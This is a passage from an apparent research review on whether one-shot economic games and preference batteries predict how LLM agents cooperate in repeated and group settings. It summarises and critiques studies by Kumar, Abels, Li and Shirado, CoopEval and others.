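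Some small models may have favoured large numbers. Qwen3 4B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 1B chose efforts of 9.9 to 10 in the weakest-link game and took 9.5 to 10 tokens from the common pool. In the collective-risk game they contributed 8.7 to 9.8 tokens a round, when little more than one was needed. These choices look extremely cooperative in the weakest-link and collective-risk games but extremely selfish in the common-pool game. A high O-Ring score could come from the same tendency, in which case it partly measures whether a model can tell one game from another. The ability controls should remove some of this effect, but three benchmark scores and a model's size are unlikely to capture everything that makes an agent good at a long task with tools.

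The scientific work may not have been much of a social dilemma either. At the prices the researchers set, a run with the median numbers of input and output tokens cost about 15 cents, well below the smallest budget of 50 cents. Only two of the 41 models used more than 50 cents on average. A larger budget made no clear difference to any of the three outcomes, so most teams probably had little reason to worry about how much the others were spending.

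Kumar and colleagues call their result a "predictive association" and say that it doesn't identify a cause. One of their experiments supports this caution. When they prompted the agents to think about others' beliefs and desires, the agents behaved differently in the games, but their reports were only slightly more complete and not clearly different in accuracy or quality. In the abstract, the researchers go further and call cooperative disposition a distinct property that general ability doesn't account for. The evidence for that claim is weaker because it depends on the controls capturing ability well.

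The study put copies of a model in groups for both the games and the scientific work, so it also doesn't show whether a lone agent's dictator game or SVO score would predict teamwork. Its results bear more directly on whether behaviour transfers from one kind of group to another.

### Testing the forecast on new models

Kumar and colleagues don't report a test on models left out of the fit. The test matters even with 41 models, because six sets of random scores would explain about 15% of the differences between the models' average results. It would also take little work, since they have already collected the data.

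A good version of the test would leave out one family of models at a time, so that closely related models couldn't help predict each other. The researchers would estimate the game scores without using any scientific results, fit the equation to the other 11 families and predict the reports of the models left out. They would then make the same predictions from the benchmark scores alone. If adding the games reduced the average error and put more pairs of models in the right order, the company could reasonably use the games to choose between candidates.

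Leaving out one of the four scientific tasks at a time would show whether the formula also applies to new kinds of tasks, and a much tighter budget would show whether it works when agents have to share. The researchers could also give each of the 41 models a dictator game and the SVO slider to see whether either score improves the predictions once the equation includes ability. This would take very little extra computing.

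## Do elicited preferences carry over to social dilemmas?

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (October 2026) is the most direct test of whether a preference measured outside any game carries over into one. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts gave three models many elicitation tasks and three social dilemmas, and used the same formula to estimate the models' preferences from each. When the models had no instructions about what to value, their choices in the elicitation tasks implied that they cared about another person's money about as much as their own, but their moves in the games implied that they barely cared about it.

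### The battery and the games

The battery has fifteen tasks, each with one or more menus, and the model picks one option from each menu. Ten tasks come from earlier research on people, and the researchers designed the other five.

In six tasks, with 165 menus, the model divides money between itself and a passive recipient. These include the SVO slider, a second SVO measure with 52 two-option choices, and budget tasks in which the recipient can gain more or less than one token for each token the model gives up. In the other nine tasks, with 55 menus, the model can give up tokens for an environmental benefit, usually a donation to a non-profit organisation and sometimes the retirement of EU emission permits. The model saw each menu or list of linked choices in a new conversation, so its earlier answers couldn't act as instructions, as they may have done in some of the questionnaire studies.

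In the games, the model plays with one scripted partner for one to five rounds. Both players get 10 tokens at the start of each round and choose at the same time how many to contribute. In the public goods game, each token contributed gives each player between 0.525 and 0.975 tokens. In the collective-risk game, if the two contributions add up to less than a target of 5, 10 or 15 tokens, both players risk losing between a quarter and all of what they kept that round.

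In the common-pool resource game, players choose how much effort to put into harvesting a shared stock. Each unit of effort earns less as total effort rises, and the stock collapses if it falls too low. In one of the game's two versions, unlike in GovSim's lake, effort earns just as much after a collapse, so players who care only about money have no reason to protect the stock.

Every game also has an environmental outcome, which the prompt reports in separate units and never adds to anyone's earnings. Contributions in the public goods game can help or harm the environment, depending on the scenario. This helps separate concern for the partner from concern for the environment, because the two sometimes lead to opposite choices.

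Abels and colleagues tell the model in the prompt what rule its partner follows, such as always contributing 5, copying the model's last move, or not cooperating for one round after a selfish move. They disclosed the rule so that the model's expectations would match the expectations assumed in their analysis. If the rule were secret, a low contribution might reflect pessimism about the partner instead of selfishness.

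The researchers created 500 scenarios for each game by varying the number of rounds, the payoffs, the partner's rule and how much money each side started with. They ran 100 of the scenarios ten times and the other 400 once, for a total of 1,400 plays of each game for each combination of model and instructions. The models were Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, all mid-sized models that the researchers could run on their own hardware. The largest commercial models may behave differently.

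### From choices to preferences

The formula gives every outcome a value:

value = [m × ((1 − a) × own + a × partner's) − q × |own − partner's| + e × environment] / 10.

Here "own" and "partner's" are the two players' total earnings in tokens. The weight on money is m, and a is the share of m that goes to the partner's money. The weight on the gap between the players is q, which is positive for an agent that dislikes inequality and negative for one that likes it. The weight on the environment is e. The absolute values of m, q and e add up to 1.

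The altruism share, a, is the closest of these to what evaluators usually mean by social preference. If a is 0.5 and only money matters, the agent values a token for its partner as much as a token for itself. If a is zero, the agent wouldn't give up one token to earn its partner ten.

One example is the last round of a public goods game with no environmental stakes. Each contributed token returns 0.6 to the contributor and gives 0.8 to the other player, who will contribute 5 tokens. The table shows the earnings from three of the eleven possible contributions. It also shows how likely a selfish agent (a = 0) and an agent that weights both players equally (a = 0.5) are to make each contribution, if neither agent cares about inequality.

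| Contribution | Model earns | Partner earns | Probability if selfish | Probability if equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 8 | 55% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 12 | 12 | 1.0% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 10 | 16 | 0.02% | 33% |

Each probability is proportional to exp(precision × value), the same kind of rule as for the token probabilities on the slider. Precision measures how reliably an agent picks the options it values more, and is set to 20 in the table.

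Suppose the model contributes nothing. The selfish preferences gave this choice a probability of 55% and the equal weights gave it 0.6%, so the observation favours the selfish preferences by a factor of about 90. For each set of preferences, the researchers multiply the probabilities of all the observed choices to get the likelihood, which is highest for the preferences that best fit the whole record. They then combine the likelihood with a prior, a starting assumption about which preferences are plausible.

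Precision is one of five behavioural tendencies that Abels and colleagues estimate together with the preferences. Another is the lapse rate, which is how often the model picks at random. If 5% of choices were lapses, the factor of 90 in the example would fall to about 51, because a generous agent might occasionally contribute nothing by accident. The other three are discounting (giving later rounds less weight), short planning (ignoring later rounds altogether on some decisions), and a tendency to repeat or avoid the previous move.

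The planning terms matter because even a selfish agent can gain by cooperating. Suppose the game in the table had one more round, in which the partner would copy the model's current contribution. Each token the model contributed now would lose it 0.4 in this round and gain it 0.8 in the next. A selfish agent that planned ahead would therefore contribute all 10 tokens, and a tester who ignored planning would mistake this for generosity.

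### What the models did without instructions

All three models had an altruism share of about 0.5 in the elicitation tasks but close to zero in every game. They also put much more weight on the environment in the elicitation tasks than in the games. Their environmental weights were close to zero in the common-pool game, as were Muse's and Qwen's in the public goods game. The weight on inequality was close to zero throughout.

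With 165 menus about other people's money, the average altruism share of 0.5 is unlikely to just reflect the prior. The prior treats every share from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, so a battery that provided no information about altruism would also return about 0.5. But this battery can clearly detect differences, since it gave an average share of 0.01 when the researchers instructed the models to care only about themselves and 0.96 when they instructed them to care only about others.

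Different preferences can lead to the same moves, so a gap between two estimates might make little difference in practice. Abels and colleagues therefore used the preferences from the elicitation tasks to predict what the models would do in the last round of each game, when choices can't affect later rounds. In every game, every model earned more from its actual choices than predicted. The difference was largest for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game, where they earned a lot and left their partners with little, although the predicted result was more balanced. Gemma showed a similar but weaker pattern.

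The public goods game provides the clearest evidence about altruism. In the other two games, a selfish agent often has good reason to do what a generous one would. Suppose that effort in the common-pool game earns nothing once the two players' total passes 24, and that the partner puts in 2. A selfish agent and one that weights both players' payoffs equally would both choose 10, the maximum. If the threshold is 12 instead, the selfish agent chooses 5 and the other chooses 4. A forecaster who assumed completely wrong preferences could still predict these moves quite well.

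Some of the under-prediction may come from the environment rather than altruism. The comparison included only scenarios in which all four outcomes could vary, so the environment was always at stake. A model that the battery rates as strongly valuing the environment should give up money to protect it, and these models gave up less than expected. Imprecise choices in the battery could have a similar effect, because they make the predicted moves more spread out and so less profitable. Neither explanation fits the public goods results very well. Contributing harms the environment in some scenarios, and Muse's and Qwen's partners ended up with too little for random error to be the main reason.

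### Whether instructions close the gap

The researchers repeated everything with 24 persona prompts. One persona cares only about its own material outcome, another cares equally about its own and other people's, and others value the environment, equality or inequality. The prompts describe these priorities in words, but the researchers had numerical targets for 23 of them that they could compare with the estimates.

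Across all the weights, targets and estimates correlated at .92 in the collective-risk game, .89 in the public goods game, .87 in the common-pool game and .83 in the elicitation tasks. These correlations are high partly because many of the targets are extreme. The table compares some of the targets with the average estimates.

| Intended weight | Estimate from games | Estimate from elicitation |
|---|---|---|
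| Altruism share of 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Altruism share of 1 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Money, 1/3 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Money, 1/2 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Money, 1 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Environment, 0 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Selfish and selfless personas played the games differently, but a persona that put a third of its weight on money was hardly distinguishable from one that put half. A company that wants an agent to strike a particular balance between profit and other goals should therefore not assume that describing the balance is enough.

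The last row helps explain the environmental gap. Even when the personas gave the environment no weight, the elicitation tasks implied a weight of 0.21. The common-pool game underestimated the weight instead, implying 0.42 for the persona that cared only about the environment, compared with 0.88 in the public goods game and 0.99 in the collective-risk game. Some of the difference between the battery and the games therefore seems to come from the tasks rather than the model's values. This isn't very surprising, since a model may not treat a donation to an environmental charity and a number of abstract "environmental units" as the same thing.

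We can't dismiss the altruism gap in the same way, because both methods recovered the extreme altruism targets well. The models mostly didn't help a scripted partner by default, but they could when the prompt told them to care about others, and the analysis could detect that help.

### What carries over from one game to another

The games predicted each other better than the elicitation tasks predicted the games, at least for some preferences. Abels and colleagues used the persona data to correlate the weights from one game with those from another. These correlations were usually about as high as the correlations with the intended targets, and sometimes higher. The elicitation results tracked environmental and material weights in the games less well.

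Altruism was a partial exception. For Gemma and Qwen, the altruism shares from the elicitation tasks correlated strongly with those from the games, as did the intended targets and the shares from other games. The battery could therefore rank personas by altruism, even though its estimates of the models' default altruism were badly wrong. But the company is choosing between candidate models, and ranking three models that all score about 0.5 is much harder than telling a selfless persona from a selfish one.

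To test predictions of individual moves, the researchers then fitted the formula to three quarters of the scenarios in each game and predicted the choices in the rest, repeating this until they had predicted every scenario. Estimating preferences and behavioural tendencies together predicted choices better than fixing the preferences at their intended values, even when the behavioural tendencies remained free to vary. It also generally predicted them better than estimating the preferences while assuming perfect planning and almost no random choice. This suggests that the models departed from both their instructions and optimal play.

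In a harder test, the researchers estimated a model's preferences and behavioural tendencies in one game and used them unchanged to predict its moves in another. They compared these predictions with those of a perfect planner that had the preferences the persona was supposed to have. In most comparisons, the transferred estimates predicted the model's actual move at least as often as the planner did. They were slightly less accurate than the planner for Qwen's moves in the common-pool game and for Muse's public goods moves when predicted from its common-pool results.

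The transferred estimates also always gave the observed choices a higher probability on average than the benchmark did, but this is less impressive because the benchmark is almost certain of every prediction and the scoring rule penalizes confident mistakes severely. The penalty is 1.2 if the model makes a move that was given a probability of 30%, and 13.8 if the probability was one in a million. Almost any forecast that allowed for some uncertainty would score better than the benchmark.

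The collective-risk game gave the best predictions for all three models. Abels and colleagues suggest this is because it resembles both of the other games: players give something up to contribute, as in the public goods game, and reaching the threshold prevents a shared loss. Estimates from the common-pool game always predicted payoffs in the public goods game less accurately than the benchmark did, probably because selfish and generous players often choose the same effort in the common-pool game.

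Besides their incentives, the three games share the same range of moves, the same kinds of disclosed partner and similar wording, so a model's response to any of these would also carry over from one game to another. The successful transfers therefore don't prove that the games reveal what a model truly values while the elicitation tasks do not. Transfer to a game with a different format could reassure the company more.

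### Whether the set-up could have produced the gap

The last round of these games involves little strategy. The partner's move is already determined by a rule available to the model, so the model is only choosing among eleven pairs of payoffs. In the earlier example, these run from 14 for the model and 8 for its partner to 10 and 16. A tester could present the same pairs as a menu in an elicitation task. The gap in the last round therefore probably comes from how the choice is presented or who the partner is, since difficulty with strategic reasoning doesn't explain it well.

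A model might care less about a partner that follows a script than about a person receiving money. *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) offers weak support for this idea. It had pairs of models play a public goods game for 20 rounds and compared two descriptions of an AI partner, not a script with a person. When both players' prompts put collective welfare first, GPT-4o contributed 2.3 points fewer out of 10 if its prompt named the partner as GPT-4o instead of "another AI agent". When both prompts put personal payoff first, it contributed 3.0 points more. With neutral prompts, the closest match to a model without a persona, none of the four models changed its contribution by more than about half a point. The larger effects also mostly disappeared when the researchers reworded the prompts, stopped repeating the rules each round and no longer asked for reasons.

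Another possibility is that explicit payoffs encourage models to maximise their own earnings. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with stories about high-stakes decisions, such as whether to limit autonomous weapons when a rival faces the same choice. In stories based on the prisoner's dilemma and chicken (a game in which both sides suffer most if neither gives way), adding numerical payoffs raised the rate of equilibrium play by 7.7 percentage points and lowered the rate of choices that maximised the total payoff by 10.6 points. The rate of these total-maximising choices fell by 15 to 30 points in several models but barely changed in four others, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Given only the payoffs and no story, models chose the equilibrium action in 91% of prisoner's dilemmas.

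This could explain part of the gap, but the elicitation tasks are full of numbers too. A menu also shows what the other person will get, while a game prompt gives a rule from which the model has to calculate it. A model that calculates only its own earnings would look selfish in the games and fair in the menus. If anything, the wording of the game prompts should have discouraged selfishness, since they describe the choice as a community contribution or as effort on a community resource.

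Reasoning may also contribute to the gap. The elicitation tasks used low reasoning effort, but the paper doesn't specify the setting for the games. Models gave less with reasoning in Li and Shirado's dictator games, so higher reasoning effort in the games could produce a gap in the observed direction. The effect would have to be very strong to reduce altruism from equal weights to almost nothing.

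The formula itself could be wrong. Anyone who infers preferences from behaviour has to assume how the two are related, and a wrong assumption can lead to wrong conclusions about the preferences. Skalse and Abate (2022) analyse this problem mathematically in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, covering both perfect optimisation and the exponential choice rule that Abels and colleagues use.

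The formula omits reciprocity. A model that contributes only when its partner does would look moderately selfish, because many of the scripted partners are uncooperative. But Muse and Qwen left their partners with little in the public goods game overall, which suggests that they did not reciprocate much.

A more serious problem is that the formula may not describe a model's habit of splitting things evenly. With an altruism share of 0.5 and no concern about inequality, every division of $10 has the same value, because the total is always $10. Yet many of the models in the dictator studies chose the even split nearly every time, which the formula can reproduce only through whatever small weight on inequality remains. A model could have one habit for dividing money and another for playing games, with no single set of weights explaining both. Fitting the formula to its choices would then show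 a change in altruism when the model had only switched habits.

The formula also treats a choice between 5 and 10 tokens as equivalent to one between 50 and 100, an assumption that may not hold. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* multiplied every payoff in a repeated prisoner's dilemma by the same factor, which ranged from 0.01 to 1,000. This left the incentives unchanged but substantially altered how often the five models cooperated, often in opposite directions for different models. The elicitation tasks come in several units, which Abels and colleagues converted to a common scale, so some of the estimated preferences might depend on the size of the numbers.

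If the formula is at fault, a better one might produce a useful forecast from the same menus. But we would still need to explain why the existing formula carries over reasonably well between games. It seems most likely that these models treat dividing money and making a move in a game as different kinds of task. A good test would be to show the model the eleven payoff pairs from the last round of a game as a menu and see whether its altruism returns to 0.5. Another version could keep the game prompt and add the partner's earnings for each move.

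The results could also be a simple effect of wording, because the study used only one description of each game and one prompt for each persona. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, found that wording can matter a lot in a similar game. Their players could take up to 30 tokens from a common pool, and the prompt suggested 26, which made sense for neither the group nor a selfish player. Across four ways of phrasing the suggestion, the probability of taking exactly 26 ranged from 49% to 100% for Gemma 4 31B and from zero to 90% for Qwen3.5 9B. Abels and colleagues' prompts contained no suggested amounts, so the same effect can't have produced their results. Even so, someone should repeat their study with several wordings before treating an altruism share near zero as a fact about these models.

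### From one partner to a group

Every game in the study paired one language model with one scripted partner, so the results are only indirect evidence about groups of several models. The company's six agents won't know one another's rules. If an agent holds back because it wrongly expects the others to do the same, a tester using this method could mistake the error for selfishness, as Abels and colleagues acknowledge. The agents will also react to one another for ten rounds, whereas the longest games in the study lasted five.

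Even a perfect estimate of altruism would be ambiguous in a larger group, because the formula includes only one other player. In the earlier four-player public goods game, each contributed token costs the contributor 0.6 and gives each of the three others 0.4. Suppose an agent has an altruism share of 0.5. If it gives the others' average earnings the same weight as its own, contributing a token is worth 0.5 × (−0.6) + 0.5 × 0.4 = −0.1, and it will contribute nothing. If it gives their total earnings that weight, the token is worth 0.5 × (−0.6) + 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.3, and it will contribute everything. These two agents would behave the same way in games with a single partner, where the average and the total are equal.

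## Does one-shot cooperation forecast repeated play?

A one-shot public goods game resembles a repeated group game much more closely than a dictator game does, so we might expect it to give better forecasts. In one study, it predicted almost exactly how often groups of identical agents would contribute over ten rounds, but it was less accurate for mixed groups. Comparisons between studies also suggest that a model's one-shot record is a poor guide to how it will act once players can reward each other, sign contracts or anticipate the end of the game.

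### From single games to ten rounds

In Li and Shirado's public goods game, each of four players either keeps 100 points or contributes them all. Contributions are doubled and split equally, so a player who contributes gets 50 points back and gives 50 to each of the others. GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 one-shot trials, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 contributed in 20.

The researchers then put the two models into groups of four, in all five possible combinations, and ran each combination 100 times, with ten rounds each time. After every round, each player learned how many of the others had contributed and how much it had earned. The players didn't know in advance that the game would repeat, or for how long.

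If every agent kept to its one-shot rate, the share of contributions would fall from 96% to 77%, 58%, 39% and finally 20% as o1 replaced the GPT-4o agents one by one. Groups with more o1 agents did contribute less and earn less. The all-o1 groups contributed about 20% of the time throughout, matching their one-shot rate. They earned 740 points on average, compared with 3,932 for the all-GPT-4o groups. These figures seem to be each group's total gain over what its members would have had if nobody contributed, and the maximum possible gain is 4,000. If so, the all-GPT-4o groups contributed about 98% of the time.

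The conditions made it unusually easy to predict repeated play from one-shot cooperation. The first round was practically the same as the one-shot test, because the players knew nothing about later rounds. Each GPT-4o agent also had little to react to, because it played with copies of itself that nearly always contributed.

In mixed groups, both models moved away from their one-shot rates. GPT-4o contributed less as the game went on, especially with more o1 agents in the group, while o1 contributed more, which narrowed the gap between them. Groups with two of each ended below 50%, compared with a forecast of 58%. The one-shot rates put the groups in the right order but did not predict how much either model would contribute by round ten. Earnings within a group would also have been misleading, because o1 agents earned more than the GPT-4o agents they played with, but all-o1 groups gained less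 than a fifth as much as all-GPT-4o groups.

### Four patterns over fifteen rounds

Li and Shirado tested only two models in repeated games, too few to show whether one-shot cooperation rates would correctly rank a larger set. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models, one of them at three levels of reasoning, in a more complicated repeated game.

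Seven copies of a model chose between two institutions in each of 15 rounds. Both institutions ran a public goods game with 20 tokens per player and a multiplier of 1.6. In the sanctioning institution, players could also spend up to 20 extra tokens rewarding or punishing each other. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took away three. Each player earned 52 tokens a round if everyone contributed everything and 40 if nobody contributed.

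| Model | Average contribution | Gave 15 or more | Gave 5 or less | Earned per round | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 92% | 0% | 46.8 | Increasingly cooperative |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 83% | 0% | 41.4 | Increasingly cooperative |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 77% | 0% | 45.7 | Increasingly cooperative |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 53% | 0% | 48.1 | Increasingly cooperative |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 66% | 30% | 37.0 | Unstable |
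| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 11% | 0% | 41.5 | No change |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 0% | 7% | 43.7 | No change |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 44% | 51% | 43.5 | Unstable |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 24% | 69% | 39.8 | Increasingly defecting |

A first contribution of 10 tokens could be the start of any of these patterns. Even the average over all 15 rounds can hide the difference. The averages for o1-preview and o3-mini on low reasoning are almost identical, but o3-mini usually gave about half its tokens, while o1-preview swung between giving a lot and giving next to nothing. (The researchers ran each of the two unstable models only once, so that label is tentative.)

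DeepSeek-V3's one-shot cooperation rate was a poor guide to its repeated play. It contributed in only 23 of Li and Shirado's 100 one-shot public goods games, compared with 96 for GPT-4o, but it contributed slightly more than GPT-4o in the repeated game. The opportunity to earn rewards may explain this, since DeepSeek-V3 chose the sanctioning institution 98% of the time.

One-shot punishment predicted repeated play no better. When Li and Shirado tested whether models would give up points to punish a player who had taken points from someone else, GPT-4o did so in 98 of 100 trials. But in the sanctioning institution, it used rewards almost exclusively. This may be partly because the one-shot game offered no way to reward anyone, and GPT-4o's groups had no free-riders to punish.

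Even an accurate forecast of contributions could have failed to predict how much the group would earn. The o3-mini groups on high reasoning contributed more than those on low reasoning but earned less, and they earned less than they would have if nobody had contributed. Their contributions should have brought each player about 47.5 tokens per round, but they earned about 10.5 less. Punishment must account for most of that gap, because each token spent on it costs the group four.

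### Why repetition changes the best move

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0.

Now suppose there is an 80% chance of another round after each one, and the partner cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever. Cooperating throughout earns an expected 2 + 0.8 × 2 + 0.8² × 2 + … = 10. Defecting immediately earns 3 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 7. A selfish player should therefore cooperate, as they should whenever the chance of another round is above 50%.

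A one-shot test would separate this selfish player from a generous one, but both would cooperate in the repeated game, which fits what Dreber and colleagues found in people. The selfish player cooperates only because its partner would retaliate if it defected. If the partner cooperated unconditionally, the selfish player would exploit it for 3 points every round. Repetition therefore rewards generosity that depends on what the other player does. A one-shot game can't test for this because the model has no earlier moves to respond to.

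Tewolde and colleagues prove a more general version of this result. If some outcome is better for every player than a given equilibrium of the one-shot game, rational players can sustain that outcome when the game is likely enough to continue. But universal defection is still an equilibrium, so we can't predict from the theory which equilibrium a group of models will reach.

A known last round closely resembles a one-shot game, so we might expect one-shot behaviour to predict that round better than the earlier ones.

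The evidence is mixed. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* tested 25 models in ten-round games. Gemini 3 models often referred to trust and reputation in their reasoning through round nine, then turned to defection in round ten, which fits Gemini 3 Flash's one-shot defection in *CoopEval*. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still cooperated 58.9% of the time in the last round, whereas people typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time. Gemini 2.0 Flash never cooperated more than 18.5% of the time in any round, although it had cooperated in 96 of Li and Shirado's 100 one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. The two studies used different prompts, but a forecast based on Gemini 2.0 Flash's one-shot figure would have been badly wrong about its repeated play.

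Cooperation seems to depend heavily on whether the players know when the game will end. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) hid the end of a 15-round prisoner's dilemma from the players, and cooperation stayed between 89% and 95% throughout. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) told the players in advance when a three-player public goods game would end. Cooperation began at roughly 40% to 60% and collapsed in the final rounds of the ten-round game, even with GPT-4o, which had kept contributing in Li and Shirado's groups. However, Huynh and colleagues had instructed some agents to be selfish, so the announced ending may not be the only cause.

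If models cooperated for the strategic reasons above, the chance of another round should also affect how much they cooperate. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which this chance made little difference to models, though it strongly affects people. In *CoopEval*'s prisoner's dilemma, average earnings were 1.86 points with a 70% chance of continuing, 1.77 with 80% and 1.84 with 90%. But all three chances are above the 50% threshold, so even a perfectly strategic player could cooperate at the same rate in each case. Testing a chance below the threshold, such as 30%, would be more informative.

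### Whether one-shot rankings survive

*CoopEval* also compares how models rank under different rules. Besides the prisoner's dilemma, the researchers used a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma, in which two players each gain by naming a slightly lower price than the other. They ran every combination of six models in each game and told the models to maximise their own points.

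They then added four ways to make cooperation more rewarding. With repetition, the same players met again. With reputation, players changed partners every round but could see what each new partner had done before. With mediation, players could let a mediator move for them, following a plan they could see in advance. With contracts, players could agree on payments that depended on how each played. The players proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts themselves.

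The scores below measure earnings. A player scores 0 when everyone defects and 1 when everyone cooperates. It can score above 1 by collecting payments from others.

| Model | One-shot | Repetition | Reputation | Mediation | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 1.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
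| Qwen3 30B | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.87 | 1.06 |
| GPT-4o | −0.13 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

In the one-shot games, GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it free-rode in about 80% of cases. The other five models almost always defected, so their one-shot cooperation rates can't be used to rank them. Their one-shot earnings differed a little, but the rank correlation between those and their earnings in repeated play was exactly zero.

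GPT-4o was the only model to cooperate in one-shot games, but it earned the least under repetition, mediation and contracts. Low earnings don't always mean low cooperation, because a generous player can lose points to selfish partners. But GPT-4o also had trouble with the rules. It sometimes recognised the best action and still chose at random to stay unpredictable, and it often failed to hand its move to a mediator when doing so would have earned it more.

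Models that did well under one set of rules didn't always do well under another. The two versions of Gemini earned the most under repetition but the least under reputation. In the first round with reputation, most models often free-rode or undercut each other. The Gemini models were the exception, and they may have earned less partly because they cooperated first.

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which users gradually switch to whichever models earn most. In the one-shot games, average earnings fell from 0.07 to 0.02 as the more cooperative agents disappeared. In the repeated games, they rose from 0.59 to 0.99, the opposite of the change one would predict from the one-shot results alone.

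The models' written reasoning suggests that they mostly cooperated out of self-interest. GPT-5.2 classified their justifications, and the most common were maximising their own payoff and playing an equilibrium strategy. This is unsurprising, since the models were instructed to maximise points, but it shows that a model can defect in every one-shot game and still cooperate when doing so earns it more points.

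### Trust in one round and in six

*Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (Ou, Eikmans and colleagues, 2025) compared one-shot and repeated versions of a trust game. Both players start with 12 points. The sender gives the receiver 0, 4, 8 or 12 points, the amount is tripled, and the receiver chooses how many points to return. The researchers tested ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard between November 2023 and January 2024 and compared them with 82 women from an earlier experiment.

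In the one-shot game, ChatGPT-4, Bard and Claude each sent about half their points, as people did. The models returned 23% to 32% of what they had, compared with 17% for people, so they looked more trustworthy. In the first round of a six-round game, people returned 34% and ChatGPT-4 returned 51%, but Bard and Claude returned only 17% to 21%. Someone relying on the one-shot results would have wrongly expected Bard and Claude to return more than people in that round.

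The results also changed between two versions of the repeated game. One lasted six rounds. In the other, the researchers rolled a die after each round and ended the game early on a six, so it lasted about four rounds on average. When told to play selfishly, Claude sent 20% of its points in the one-shot game, 66% in the first round of the six-round game and 18% in the first round of the game with the die. The small difference in expected length can't easily explain the drop from 66% to 18%.

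People also adjusted to their partners much more than the models did. When a receiver returned 10 percentage points more, human senders raised their next transfer by about 14 points, while ChatGPT-4 barely changed its own. But the study is weak evidence about how separate agents would play, because in each request one model played both sides of several games in a single conversation.

### When rivalry changes the opening move

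Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, found that one-shot cooperation, which we have so far treated as fixed, can depend on how the tournament is set up. Six copies of a model played matches of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and either player could end a match early. In one condition, each player faced all the others and tried to get the highest personal score. In another, two teams of three competed, and players faced only the other team. The third combined the two, with matches both within and between teams.

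The researchers hid the opponent's identity and team in the first round of each match and used the opening move to measure one-shot cooperation. The first number in each cell is the percentage of opening moves that were cooperative, and the second is the percentage of all moves that were.

| Condition | Qwen3 14B | Phi-4 reasoning | Cogito 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated contact | 27, 22 | 29, 21 | 61, 50 |
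| Team rivalry | 26, 23 | 29, 13 | 71, 59 |
| Both | 39, 32 | 43, 43 | 65, 55 |

Opening moves correctly predicted that Cogito would cooperate most in every condition. They were less useful for the other two models, which opened almost identically under team rivalry but then cooperated at quite different rates. Cogito did worst on questions about the rules and the state of the game, so some of its cooperation may have come from confusion.

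Adding rivalry to repeated contact raised opening cooperation by 12 to 14 percentage points for Qwen3 and Phi-4. Tonini and Galke compare this to a theory of human cooperation in which competition with outsiders strengthens cooperation within a group.

A simpler explanation is that the agents cooperated because their opponent might be a teammate. In the combined condition, 6 of the 15 matches were between teammates, and cooperating with a teammate always raises the pair's total score. With rivalry alone, an unknown opponent was never a teammate. The prompts also changed the stated goal from the highest personal score to the highest group and personal score, which could have raised cooperation without any rivalry. Either way, a one-shot cooperation rate measured under one set of tournament rules may not hold under another, even if each round's payoffs are the same.

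### Whether reasoning makes models less cooperative

Li and Shirado concluded that reasoning reduces cooperation, and their one-shot results mostly support this. In the public goods game, the cooperation rate was 100% for Google's non-reasoning model and 2% for its reasoning model. For DeepSeek's models, the rates were 23% and zero. The rate fell only from 99% to 93% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the one model that played both with and without reasoning.

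When GPT-4o had to write out its reasoning in a set number of steps, its cooperation rate fell from 96% to 33% with 15 steps. GPT-4o generated the steps itself, and in one example the last step was to ensure its self-interest. The content of the steps may therefore have mattered more than their number.

Later results are less consistent. In the sanctioning study, the reasoning models contributed less than the others overall, but o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned more. In *CoopEval*, Gemini 3 Flash defected in one-shot games with or without reasoning, and it earned nearly the same in both modes when games were repeated. *CoopEval*'s instruction to maximise points may have hidden a difference between the modes, since Li and Shirado's prompts included no such goal. Kumar and colleagues also found that reasoning versions were no less cooperative.

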